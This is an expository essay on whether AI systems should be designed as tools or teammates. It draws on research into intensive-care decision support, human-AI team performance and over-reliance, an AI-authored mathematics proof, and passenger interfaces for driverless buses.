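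The opposing tradition, which treats computers as teammates, is older than Shneiderman's. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* traces it to the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, who in 1960 wanted people to think with a computer as they would with a colleague "whose competence supplements your own". The same idea can be used against Shneiderman's argument from distinctive capabilities. Good teams combine people who can do different things, so a machine's differences from people are a reason to want it on the team. Shneiderman's point is a reason not to make machines imitate people, but a machine can be a teammate without imitating them.

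Researchers on human-AI teaming also respond to the concern about responsibility by noting that teams can have leaders. A 2022 report on human-AI teaming by the US National Academies says that people should be in charge of these teams for both ethical and practical reasons. In an influential paper on making automation a "team player", Gary Klein and colleagues (2004) wrote that team members should be able to predict and redirect one another. This overlaps a good deal with Shneiderman's requirement that people be able to foresee and change what a machine will do.

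The overlap continues in newer work. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* argues that a person and an AI system need a "shared mental model", meaning a common understanding of the task, the equipment, each member's strengths and who does what. It proposes that machines build this understanding by explaining themselves and that the two then adapt to each other. A surgeon's knowledge of the da Vinci covers the same four topics. The difference is in the adaptation, because a machine that keeps changing to suit its user becomes harder to predict. Someone using it as a tool would consider that a fault, while someone working with it as a teammate might accept it if they worked better together.

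### What happens when people hear the word "team"

In *Can computers be teammates?* (1996), Clifford Nass, B.J. Fogg and Youngme Moon tested the teammate framing directly. They had 56 people work with a computer on a desert survival exercise, ranking items by how useful they would be. The researchers told some participants that they and the computer were a team and would be evaluated together, and told others that only their own work would be evaluated.

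People who believed their evaluation depended on the computer saw it as more similar to themselves and rated its information as better and friendlier. They also changed their own rankings more to match the computer's. Merely giving the person and the computer the same team name did not have these effects.

This result supports Shneiderman, though Nass and colleagues presented it as evidence that people readily team up with computers. People deferred more to the computer even though it had not become any more accurate. That deference would help if the computer's advice were good but do harm if it were faulty. The experiment is small and old, and participants exchanged text with a computer about a single puzzle, so it gives little idea of how large the effect would be among surgeons or engineers today.

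Later studies mostly set aside whether AI systems are tools or teammates and measure how well people and these systems perform together. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making a decision, while results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something. Adding the AI system improved results when people alone were better than the system, but adding a person tended to worsen results when the system alone was better.

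Teaming researchers therefore cannot assume that a partnership outperforms its members, and Shneiderman cannot assume that human control improves a decision. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result from an experiment in which 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble worked on product ideas. Individuals with an AI chatbot did about as well as pairs of people without one. But the participants typed requests into the chatbot and decided what to keep, so it could equally be called a supertool. The experiment shows that the software was useful, but not which name helps people use it well.

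### A proof signed by Claude

In 2020, Shneiderman supported his argument about creativity by observing that scientific papers always have human authors. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page mathematics paper signed by its model Claude. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a December 2026 post on the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the paper's argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

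The problem concerns operators, which are rules that turn each vector in a space into a vector in the same space while respecting addition and scaling. A subspace M is invariant under an operator T if T keeps every vector of M in M, so that T(M) ⊆ M. On a finite-dimensional complex space with at least two dimensions, every operator has an invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space, because it has an eigenvector, a non-zero vector that it only rescales, and the multiples of that vector form such a subspace.

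An operator on an infinite-dimensional space may have no eigenvector. The shift operator, which turns the sequence (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) into (0, x₁, x₂, …), has none. It still has an invariant subspace, since it turns any sequence that begins with 0 into another that begins with 0. For decades, mathematicians asked whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, the standard setting for quantum mechanics, has a closed invariant subspace other than {0} and the whole space. Claude's paper proves that some do not by constructing one. Applying this operator repeatedly to any non-zero vector produces vectors whose linear combinations come arbitrarily close to every vector in the space.

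Shneiderman's claim, taken literally, was already false in 2020. Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, has listed his computer as an author since around 1990, under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, and some of the papers have no other author. But Zeilberger wrote the programs and knew what kind of calculation they would do, so a machine's signature alone would not refute the substance of the claim. With the invariant subspace problem, the model found the idea that mathematicians had been missing. This does refute the substance of the claim, along with any general statement that machines cannot do original work in mathematics.

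One could defend the claim by crediting the people who built Claude, but the same logic would credit a mathematician's teachers with her theorems. One could also define creativity as something only people have, but then no evidence could count against the claim.

Some of Shneiderman's argument still holds, because people posed this problem, considered it important and chose to publish the answer. A proof is also unusually easy to check, so this success is weaker evidence about work whose quality is a matter of taste. The paper also doesn't make Claude a teammate, because a system can find a proof without being good to work with. But the word "supertool" fits this case somewhat awkwardly, because it suggests that the essential idea comes from the user. Coding agents raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.

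The argument from responsibility still holds. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises academic journals, said in 2023 that AI tools cannot be authors of papers because they cannot take responsibility for the work. In a case brought by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, a US appeals court ruled in 2025 that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. Claude cannot own its paper, answer a complaint about it or pay damages. If the proof had contained an error, Anthropic would have had to withdraw it, which would have been somewhat embarrassing. A surgical robot that devised a new way to close an artery could be just as original, but if the patient died, the family's lawyers would hold the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer responsible.

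## Decision support for intensive-care doctors

IMEDALytics, the intensive-care project that Wallach and colleagues describe, set out to help with a very common hospital decision, how much fluid to give a patient through a drip. Patients in intensive care lose fluid through bleeding, fever or leaking blood vessels, and staff have to replace it quickly so that the organs get enough blood and oxygen. Too much fluid, however, can collect in the lungs. According to *IMEDALytics*, an article for the design firm Ergosign (Kaltenhauser and Rheinstädter, 2019), staff must judge whether the patient needs fluid at all, which solution to use and how much to give. A mistake can leave the patient needing long-term care or ventilation.

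Ergosign's partners were the electronics company Philips, the university hospital in Aachen and two universities. They planned to spend three years building software that combined written treatment guidelines with patient data. Language-processing programs would extract the guidelines, and other programs would compare the patient with many earlier ones. The software would then estimate risks, suggest a treatment and help staff monitor its effect, but a person would always make the final decision.

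### The design cycle

Ergosign said it would follow ISO 9241-210, the international standard for human-centred design. The standard describes a cycle of four activities:

1. Study the users, their tasks and the place where they work.
2. State what they need from the system.
3. Produce designs, from rough sketches to working prototypes.
4. Evaluate the designs against the stated needs.

If the evaluation reveals a problem, the team goes back to whichever activity went wrong. Without an evaluation, designers who have misunderstood a hospital ward may not find out until the product is in use.

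For the first activity, the designers used contextual inquiry, which means watching people work and questioning them as they do it. Observation can reveal habitual steps that people often don't think to mention in an interview. Kaltenhauser and Rheinstädter's second *IMEDALytics* article (2021) describes three visits to intensive-care units at the University Hospital of Aachen and Dortmund Hospital.

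The designers found that treatment depended on a lot of conversation. Doctors briefed other doctors at the end of a shift, nurses briefed nurses and doctors, and staff asked each other for second opinions in between. Doctors chose the therapy but saw each patient at fairly long intervals, so they relied on nurses, who saw the patients more often, to report whether the treatment was working. The wards were noisy, and staff walked long distances between rooms and rarely got a break.

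One of the two hospitals kept digital records and the other used standardised paper sheets. Paper records are a serious obstacle for software that learns from data and updates its advice as a patient changes. Somebody there would have to type in the figures, adding work to a job that already left little time for rest.

Wallach and colleagues explain that the team turned its observations into user journeys, which are charts showing what one kind of user does in the course of their work, whom they deal with and where things go badly. The team also wrote personas, descriptions of invented but typical users, for ward doctors, nurses and doctors doing research. These included an assistant doctor called Hanna Tolle and a nursing specialist called Peter Busch. Personas help a team discuss particular people instead of "the user", though they are only as accurate as the observations behind them.

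Staff wanted help at every stage, from deciding whether to treat a patient to checking the result, and doctors in particular wanted to follow the system's reasoning. The designers noticed that showing this reasoning could conflict with the need to act quickly. A doctor planning the day's treatment may want to see all of it, but in an emergency the same doctor may make more mistakes if it fills the screen.

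The project also produced academic work. *You Have to Piece the Puzzle Together* (Kaltenhauser, Rheinstädter and colleagues, 2020) draws out implications for designing decision support in intensive care, including that a system for fluid therapy should help staff work together. In a related design exercise, *Designing positive experience for nurses in intensive care*, Zumbruch, Kaltenhauser and Knobel (2020) asked five nurses which parts of fluid therapy were good for their own well-being. They then designed a concept meant to make nurses feel competent and popular. Pleasant tools are worth providing for tired staff, but feeling competent does not ensure that a nurse gives the right dose.

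Ergosign's articles and the talk abstract cover the first two activities well and the fourth in much less detail. They do not report patient outcomes, how many people the designers observed, whether the suggested doses were accurate, how often doctors accepted them, or whether anyone chose better treatment with the interface than without it. The project is therefore good evidence that designers can learn a lot about a ward in three visits, but no evidence that the resulting system improves care.

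Evidence from elsewhere on software-guided fluid therapy is also thin. *Machine Learning–Guided Fluid Resuscitation for Acute Pancreatitis Improves Outcomes* (2025) compared how much fluid patients with an inflamed pancreas had received with how much the software would have recommended. Patients who received much more than the recommended amount did worse. But doctors tend to give sicker patients more fluid, so the extra fluid may not have caused the harm. One of the paper's authors worked for the company that makes the software, and another was its chief scientific adviser.

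### Making a suggestion without taking over

Wallach and colleagues wanted to protect doctors' sense of their own competence, but that sense does not always match their ability. A doctor may feel redundant even though their judgement is as good as ever, or feel confident while their skills fade.

Poncette, Spies and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Requirements of Future Patient Monitoring in the Intensive Care Unit*, interviewed 15 doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists at a Berlin hospital. The staff thought AI-based decision support could be useful, but they did not fully trust it and feared losing clinical skills. One doctor predicted that people who relied on calculated values without understanding the physiology behind them would make mistakes.

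There is now some evidence that skills do fade. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one growth that can become cancer in 28% of patients before its introduction and in 22% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the workload may also have changed. But the fall of six percentage points is worrying because these doctors had long experience and the comparison covered only a few months before and after the AI was introduced.

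Venkatesh Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive-care clinicians use an AI system that recommended treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some ignored the recommendations, some relied on them, and some treated them as one piece of evidence among several. Others "negotiated", following one part of a recommendation and rejecting another. These negotiators used the system much as Shneiderman would want, and an interface with only an "accept" button would not suit them.

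A doctor who is about to make a serious mistake ought to become less sure, so designers shouldn't try to protect a doctor's confidence in every case. One common proposal is to ask for the doctor's own assessment before showing the machine's. This keeps the doctor in practice at making assessments and makes any disagreement obvious. It also adds a step, which may take too long when a patient's blood pressure is collapsing.

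### Explaining a result or exploring the data

Explainable AI aims to help people understand why a system produced a particular output. Most methods add the explanation afterwards. A program that recommends 500 ml of fluid might list low blood pressure and a fast pulse as the main factors, while one that reads X-rays might colour the areas that influenced its result.

Shneiderman prefers to prevent the confusion. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ethics and Practice*, he uses the example of a mortgage application. A conventional system rejects the application and then gives reasons. In his alternative, the applicant moves sliders for income, savings and loan size, and sees at once which combinations the lender would approve. In fluid therapy, a doctor could similarly drag the dose from 250 ml to 500 ml and watch the predicted blood pressure change.

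Exploring a model with sliders works better for mortgage applications than for patient care. The lender uses a rule to decide who gets a loan, so the sliders accurately show applicants how changes would affect the decision. A medical model only estimates how a body will respond, and if it was trained on records in which the sickest patients received the most fluid, it may predict that more fluid makes people worse. A doctor who explores such a model learns how the model behaves and could easily mistake this for how the patient would respond.

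However, explanations after the fact have not done well in tests with doctors. Myura Nagendran and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses for patient cases shown on a computer. An AI suggestion changed the doses they chose, but adding a list of the factors behind it had no further effect. Doctors who called the explanation useful were no more likely to have been influenced by it. This casts doubt on relying on interviews, as IMEDALytics did, to find out what kind of explanation staff need.

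Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help people notice that an AI model is biased. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of sudden breathing failure. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with a reasonably good model and fell by 11.3 points with one that the researchers had made systematically biased. The explanations coloured the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. With the biased model, these parts were often irrelevant to the diagnosis, but showing them reduced the loss only to 9.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

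Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) offer a plausible reason for such failures. In their experiments with computer mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they were given explanations that made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze. A busy person has little reason to read an explanation that is hard to check. By that standard, a note that the patient's potassium is high is useful because the doctor can look it up, whereas a coloured X-ray is less useful because the doctor has to read the X-ray again.

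Cynthia Rudin (2019) argued that for high-stakes decisions, designers should replace complicated models with ones simple enough for people to inspect directly. Intensive-care doctors already use some, such as the SOFA score, which scores the condition of six organ systems from 0 to 4 each and adds up the results. But even a clear model covers only the variables it contains. In *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Transparent and Trustworthy Decision Support Systems* (Clark et al., 2026), seven intensive-care clinicians interviewed in groups described decisions that depend on a much wider range of factors than any score includes.

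### A simulated crisis in Würzburg

A simulation can show what happens when two people under pressure have to agree on a diagnosis, which interviews and written cases cannot. In *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*, Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues (2025) recreated an operating theatre at a large German teaching hospital, with a computer-controlled manikin as the patient and two colleagues acting as surgeons. Fourteen pairs, each an anaesthetist and a nurse, faced the same emergency. Half of the pairs, chosen at random, had a decision support system called Cassandra.

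The emergency was malignant hyperthermia, a rare reaction to certain anaesthetic drugs in people with a particular genetic defect. It can become life-threatening within minutes, but its early signs, such as a racing heart and rising carbon dioxide, can have many other causes. The team must stop the triggering drug and give an antidote, dantrolene.

Cassandra fits Shneiderman's ideas quite well, because the team starts with its own tentative diagnosis. Someone enters it, and a touchscreen above the patient displays it with six alternatives in order of probability. Each diagnosis has a row of boxes for its symptoms, with the most important on the left. Green boxes mark symptoms the patient has, grey boxes mark absent symptoms, and blue boxes mark symptoms for the team to check. Users can overrule the system by swiping a symptom in or out. In this Wizard-of-Oz study, a researcher in the next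 room updated the boxes by hand.

| | With Cassandra | Without Cassandra |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to ordering dantrolene | 545 seconds | 519 seconds |
| Spread of those times (standard deviation) | 173 seconds | 284 seconds |
| Teams that ordered a blood gas test | All | Some |
| Workload score, anaesthetists | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| Workload score, nurses | 7.7 | 10.7 |

Wolf and colleagues expected faster diagnoses with Cassandra but did not find them. However, with only seven teams in each group, the results are compatible with Cassandra making teams about four minutes faster or five minutes slower, so the trial provides very little evidence about speed. Only the nurses' workload differed between the groups by more than chance would easily explain.

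The recordings are more informative than the averages. Without Cassandra, the anaesthetist usually telephoned a senior physician while the nurse listened to one side of the call. In five of the six teams that did this, the call did not affect the diagnosis, because the anaesthetist had already made up their mind. With Cassandra, both members of the team worked through the symptoms on the screen, pointing at boxes and saying what they thought. Anaesthetists still led, but nurses could use the display as evidence. In one team, a nurse counted the green boxes aloud to persuade a hesitant anaesthetist to start treatment.

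However, the teams with Cassandra were slower to act on a suspicion. Teams without it often turned off the anaesthetic gas before they were sure, which was the right thing to do and would have done little harm if they had been wrong. Teams with Cassandra tended to keep checking symptoms while the gas stayed on. The study's main measure of efficiency, time to the final diagnosis, does not capture this delay. A better design might prompt the team to take any safe precaution while it continues investigating.

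The seven teams with Cassandra used it only once, in one scenario, and the study could not measure long-term outcomes because the patient was a manikin. The study also could not test what happens when the system is wrong, because the hidden researcher knew the manikin's condition and the teams' suspicion was correct.

### Who decides, and when

Much of intensive care lacks the recognisable moment of decision that Würzburg's emergency had. Becker and Hoyer (2024), in *The anatomy of clinical decision-making*, spent 27 months observing the introduction of a decision support system in the intensive-care unit of a large academic hospital. The system was meant to help decide when a patient could safely leave. This decision emerged gradually from the work of several people in different places, but the system's designers had assumed that one doctor made it at one particular time. A recommendation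 addressed to one doctor therefore did not match how the unit decided.

This supports the method Ergosign used, because watching handovers on the ward would probably have cast doubt on the assumption. But it is a problem for Shneiderman's framework, since "the user" who is supposed to be in control may not be one person. ICT&health's *Explainable AI helps doctors assess safe ICU discharge* describes Pacmed Critical, a Dutch product that estimates a patient's risk of returning to intensive care or dying unexpectedly within seven days of leaving. The physician remains accountable for the decision, but the nurse who noticed that the patient was confused overnight may have influenced it more than the physician did.

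Staff can also agree with good advice and still not follow it. *Investigating Why Clinicians Deviate from Standards of Care* (2024) examined a protocol for taking patients off ventilators, using more than 40 hours of observation, 17 interviews and four workshops in three American intensive-care units. Few disagreed with the protocol, but clinicians were often unsure whether it applied to a particular patient, and they gave priority to tasks they were more certain about. A system that only repeated the protocol would therefore not have helped them much.

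Some researchers now study the decision before building a model. In *When, where, who, what, and why?*, de Hond, Vosslamber and colleagues (2025) propose a workflow analysis for this purpose and note that few of the many AI tools in development for clinicians have reached practice. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026) describes a pilot on when to remove a patient's breathing tube. Doctors who remove it too early may have to put it back, but each unnecessary day with it brings a risk of complications. The pilot begins with how staff make that decision and how to tell whether support has improved it.

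### Does the doctor improve the result?

Leaving the final decision to a doctor is a safeguard only if the doctor makes better decisions than the software would alone. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone gave reason to doubt this. On average, people working with AI performed about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, though about 0.64 better than people alone. Explanations from the AI made no clear difference. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used systems far weaker than today's, so the review is best read as evidence about earlier systems.

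In a 2024 trial of 50 US doctors, Ethan Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 hardly improved diagnosis. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Many doctors seem to have used it as a search engine or dismissed its answers. In a 2025 trial of 92 doctors, the same group tested treatment decisions. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone. They also spent around two minutes longer on each case.

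Selin Everett and colleagues (2025) tested a different way for doctors and AI to work together. The doctor and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then wrote a comparison of where they agreed and disagreed. Among 70 clinicians, accuracy was 75% with ordinary reference materials, 82% when the clinician went first and 85% when the AI did, so this way of working clearly helped the doctors. The AI alone scored 90%. The trial was too small to distinguish this reliably from the combined results, but there was no sign that the doctors' input made the AI more accurate.

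The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose a machine is right in a share *a* of cases and a doctor reviews every suggestion. The doctor wrongly overrules a share *r* of the correct suggestions and puts right a share *c* of the wrong ones. The accuracy of the final decisions is then

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

and the review improves on the machine alone only if (1 − a)c is greater than ar. The table assumes a doctor who overrules 10% of correct suggestions and corrects half of the wrong ones.

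| Machine alone | After the doctor's review | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74% | +14 points |
| 75% | 80% | +5 points |
| 90% | 86% | −4 points |
| 98% | 89% | −9 points |

The same doctor raises overall accuracy when the machine's accuracy is below about 83%, but lowers it when the machine is more accurate than that. To improve on a machine that is right 98% of the time while catching half of its errors, the doctor could overrule only about 1% of its correct suggestions. A doctor who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they catch the one error that would have killed somebody.

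Machines have since moved further down this table. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study, published in *Science*, in which Microsoft's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

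The gap is large enough to rule out any general claim that doctors diagnose better than machines from the same information. However, the study is a limited test of intensive care. In a simulated case, information arrives in words on request, and the patient does not deteriorate in the meantime. Nobody has to notice that a monitor lead has come loose or that the patient looks worse than expected from the measurements. The cases end with a diagnosis, while intensive-care staff often already know the diagnosis and have to adjust treatment for days. The figures also compare the system with physicians working without it, so they do not show how well a physician using it would do.

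The best evidence from real patients comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, more than 105,000 women were randomly assigned to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read most scans, and the software marked suspicious areas and sent only the riskiest scans to a second radiologist. Jessie Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported that cancers appeared between screening rounds in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the ordinary screening group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial shows that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The trial had no group screened by AI alone, so it also cannot show how much the radiologists added.

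### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's suggestion when it is wrong and the user could have known better. Users who trust a good system also accept most of its suggestions, so over-reliance looks the same as justified trust until the system makes an error. The better the system, the less practice its users get at catching errors, which is one of Bainbridge's ironies.

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how deliberate errors in AI suggestions affect doctors. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate mistakes. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who received correct suggestions. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Current systems are wrong in far fewer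 than half of cases, so the trial exaggerates the harm to expect in practice, but it does show that general training in critical evaluation protects doctors only weakly against AI errors.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", interface designs that make people think before they accept an AI's answer. Participants had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But participants least liked the designs that reduced it most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. A company that judges its product by user satisfaction, or by how readily people adopt it, would probably remove them.

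They also suit some intensive-care decisions better than others. A doctor planning the next day's fluids has time to write down a dose before seeing the software's. In a crisis like the one in Würzburg, a forced delay could do more harm than the errors it prevents. Ergosign's designers noticed this conflict between transparency and speed on the wards, and a single interface is unlikely to resolve it for both situations.

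One system in everyday use avoids the problem by running in the background. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, which the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health developed and tested with OpenAI. Clinicians record their findings and decisions as usual while the software checks them. It shows green if it finds no problems, yellow for advice that the clinician may ignore and red for a possible danger that the clinician must look at before continuing. In 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, as judged by independent doctors. Patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries.

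Here the clinician decides first and the software checks the decision, whereas usually a tired human supervises the software. This guards against over-reliance on wrong suggestions, because the software often makes none. A clinician could still come to treat a green light as proof that nothing is wrong. Early results at Penda were disappointing until managers coached staff and followed up on ignored alerts, so some of the improvement came from the managers' work.

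## Driverless buses and taxis: what control is left to passengers and operators

Passengers in a driverless vehicle cannot reject the machine's decisions the way a doctor can reject advice from decision-support software, because the vehicle carries out each driving decision before they could object. In APEROL, the second project that Wallach and colleagues describe, designers set out to learn what people need in such a vehicle. They designed a service of small public buses that passengers would book by phone and share with strangers. Hardly any driverless vehicles were in service at the time, so the designers had to imitate the ride.

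### What leaves with the driver

Besides driving, a bus driver answers questions, waits for someone running to catch the bus, and deals with a passenger who falls ill or frightens the others. In *Chat or Tap?*, Flohr, Kalinke and colleagues (2021) argue that an interface has to take over parts of this role before, during and after the ride.

| Stage | What a driver can offer | What the interface has to supply |
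|---|---|---|
| Before | A visible person to ask, some patience with latecomers | Booking, directions to the pick-up point, a way to recognise the right vehicle, how long it will wait |
| During | Answers, reassurance, an unplanned stop, help in an emergency | Position and arrival time, a way to change or end the trip, contact with a person |
| After | Directions, someone to complain to | Directions to the final destination, onward connections, a way to rate the service |

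Passengers need help finding a bus that has no fixed stops. Hub, Wilbrink and Oehl, of the German Aerospace Center, developed a phone display that uses augmented reality (graphics laid over a view of the real surroundings) to guide passengers to a "virtual stop" and point out the approaching shuttle.

Shared rides are harder to design for. People who tried a simulated ride asked what the vehicle would do if a passenger refused to get off, boarded without a ticket or had an emergency. *Context-Based Prototyping of Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis (Flohr, 2023), includes a study in which 24 people took simulated rides by day and by night. Details about fellow passengers, such as a name and photo, improved the night rides but mattered less by day. A driver makes a night bus feel safer without passengers having to share such details, and the participants worried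 about giving theirs to strangers.

Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a driverless taxi ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a driverless taxi and demanded the phone number of the woman inside. The car stayed still, as it should when people are in its way, but a human driver might have reversed or shouted at them. However, some drivers harass their passengers, and a driverless car removes that risk.

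### A bus ride in an office

The designers first built a simulator from ordinary office equipment. They filmed a drive through city traffic with three cheap cameras in the car's windows, then projected the films onto three walls around six seats. Car simulators are usually expensive because they have to respond to a steering wheel and pedals, but a film was enough here because bus passengers don't steer.

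Nine design professionals tried the simulated ride first and asked for more sounds, such as doors opening and closing. Then 31 members of the public each took two rides of about 14 minutes. On one ride, an actor playing another passenger got on and off; on the other, participants only heard footsteps. They rated the ride with the actor as more realistic (4.2 against 3.8 out of 5), but a standard questionnaire on the feeling of being there showed no clear difference. They also had slightly more motion sickness with the actor. Flohr concluded that using an actor is generally not worth the effort.

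A film of a journey cannot reproduce the feel of braking or bends, and it always ends the same way. The next step was therefore a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. Designers can use this method in real traffic to test a machine that does not exist yet. It depends on deception, so researchers need a convincing cover story and have to tell participants the truth afterwards.

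The method is also limited as a way to study control. The hidden driver is competent and tries to drive smoothly, so passengers do not experience what it is like to ride in a driverless vehicle that misjudges a junction.

### Tapping or typing

Flohr and colleagues used the film simulator to compare two phone apps for the bus service. One had maps, menus and buttons, and the other was a chatbot called AVA, to which passengers typed requests. Shneiderman would favour the first app, since he wants people to see the available actions and dislikes machines that imitate people.

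The team first asked 70 people what kind of chatbot they would like. Most preferred the bus company's logo to a human or robotic face, and preferred "your shuttle will be there in 5 minutes" to "I'll be there in 5 minutes". This supports Shneiderman's view, though some who later used the chatbot wanted it to call them by name or make small talk.

In the main study, 17 people used the chatbot and 17 used the graphical app. Each person made two journeys. One went to plan, and on the other they had to change the departure time and then, while on board, the destination. The researchers predicted that people would prefer the graphical app on the smooth journey and the chatbot when plans changed, because a chatbot can explain a problem and suggest a way round it.

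People found the service more satisfying and more attractive with the graphical app than with the chatbot. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated its attractiveness at 2.0 and 1.8 for the two journeys with the app, against 1.4 and 1.3 with the chatbot. The predicted pattern appeared in only one of six measures, how much people intended to use the service, so Flohr and colleagues rejected all four of their hypotheses. That may be slightly too strict. One positive result in six tests could be luck, but this one (p = 0.005) remains significant after the usual correction for six tests, which requires p to be below about 0.008. People may therefore want a conversation when something goes wrong, though a stated intention after one imaginary trip is weak evidence of what they would do.

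In an earlier test by five design professionals, the chatbot scored below average on dependability, which covers how predictable and controllable a product feels. Some users also reached dead ends because it did not recognise their wording. Today's language models would correctly interpret nearly all of these requests, but they may not make the chatbot more predictable, since a user still cannot see in advance what it can do.

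Neither app gave passengers much control over a shared bus, where giving one passenger more control can leave the others with less. Someone who wanted a new destination had to get off at the next suitable place and book another ride, because a detour would have delayed everyone else. A private taxi doesn't have this restriction.

The team recommended a graphical app with some conversational features. Of the 34 participants, 15 felt they had too little information during the ride, and this was about equally common with both apps.

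### A display for a bus that a person was driving

The on-road study tested whether passengers feel better if they can see what the vehicle has detected. Thirty people rode through a German city in the back of an electric Mercedes minivan. The researchers told them that it drove itself and that the man in front was there only because the law required a safety driver. A curtain hid him, and a television showed the view through the windscreen.

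Each participant saw three versions of the display, for about ten minutes per version. The simplest showed only "System: OK". The second added running totals of the pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic signs in view, and the most detailed also drew coloured boxes around them.

| | Status only | Status and totals | Status, totals and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (−2 to 2) | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
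| Understandable and predictable (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Feeling of safety (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Participants who liked it best | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The boxes made the vehicle seem more useful and easier to understand, but the differences in trust and felt safety could be due to chance. Half the participants liked the boxes best, but a third ranked them last, and in 16 of the 30 sessions people called them annoying, irritating or distracting. In *Prototyping for autonomous driving*, an article for Ergosign, Barra, Flohr and Wallach (2025) report a "strong preference" for the boxes, which overstates the results.

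A more serious problem is that the boxes had nothing to do with the driving. A webcam and a small computer produced them while a person steered. The researchers had warned participants that the display did not use the vehicle's own sensors, and one participant noticed the van braking for a traffic light before the display had recognised it. Yet participants' ratings of how well they understood the system rose by almost a point on a five-point scale, even though no self-driving system was there to understand. A bus company could get the same improvement from a display that explained nothing, so designers should also test whether passengers can predict what the vehicle will do next.

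Afterwards, 22 of the 30 said they had believed the van was driving itself. One had praised the system for handling unforeseen events without problems. These people had accepted a human driver's decisions as a machine's, which suggests that smooth driving reassures passengers at least as much as any screen.

Most participants (23 of 30) also wanted to choose what the display showed, and several wanted to change the route, press an emergency button or speak to a human operator. None of these controls would let passengers drive the bus, and nobody tested whether they would work in an emergency. The APEROL studies mainly measured whether people would accept driverless buses. Their advice on acceptance is good, but they provide little evidence on how much control passengers need.

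### Six levels and a crash in Florida

Engineers describe self-driving vehicles with a scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), first published in 2014.

| Level | What the vehicle does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | At most gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
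| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly and corrects mistakes |
| 3, conditional automation | Drives in certain conditions, such as motorway traffic jams | May look away but must take over when asked |
| 4, high automation | Drives in certain areas and weather, and stops safely by itself if necessary | Rides as a passenger |
| 5, full automation | Drives wherever a human driver could | Rides as a passenger |

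Shneiderman objects that on this scale, as on Sheridan and Verplank's, more automation always means less human control. For the driving itself, as for any single decision, that trade-off seems unavoidable. The current version of the standard also states that a higher level is not necessarily better. His criticism is stronger when applied to what the scale leaves out. Two taxis could both be level 4 but differ a great deal in whether passengers can change the destination, stop the car or reach a person who can help.

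On his chart, Shneiderman rates cars from 1980 as having modest automation and a lot of human control. He rates the self-driving cars of 2020 as having high automation but too little human control, and hopes that by 2040 reliable cars will have plenty of both. In his Issues in Science and Technology essay, he calls the goal "safety-first cars". Manufacturers would improve proven features such as collision avoidance and give drivers better interfaces. Cars would also exchange information with one another, and regional centres modelled on air traffic control would oversee thousands of them, adjust speed limits for the weather and track near misses.

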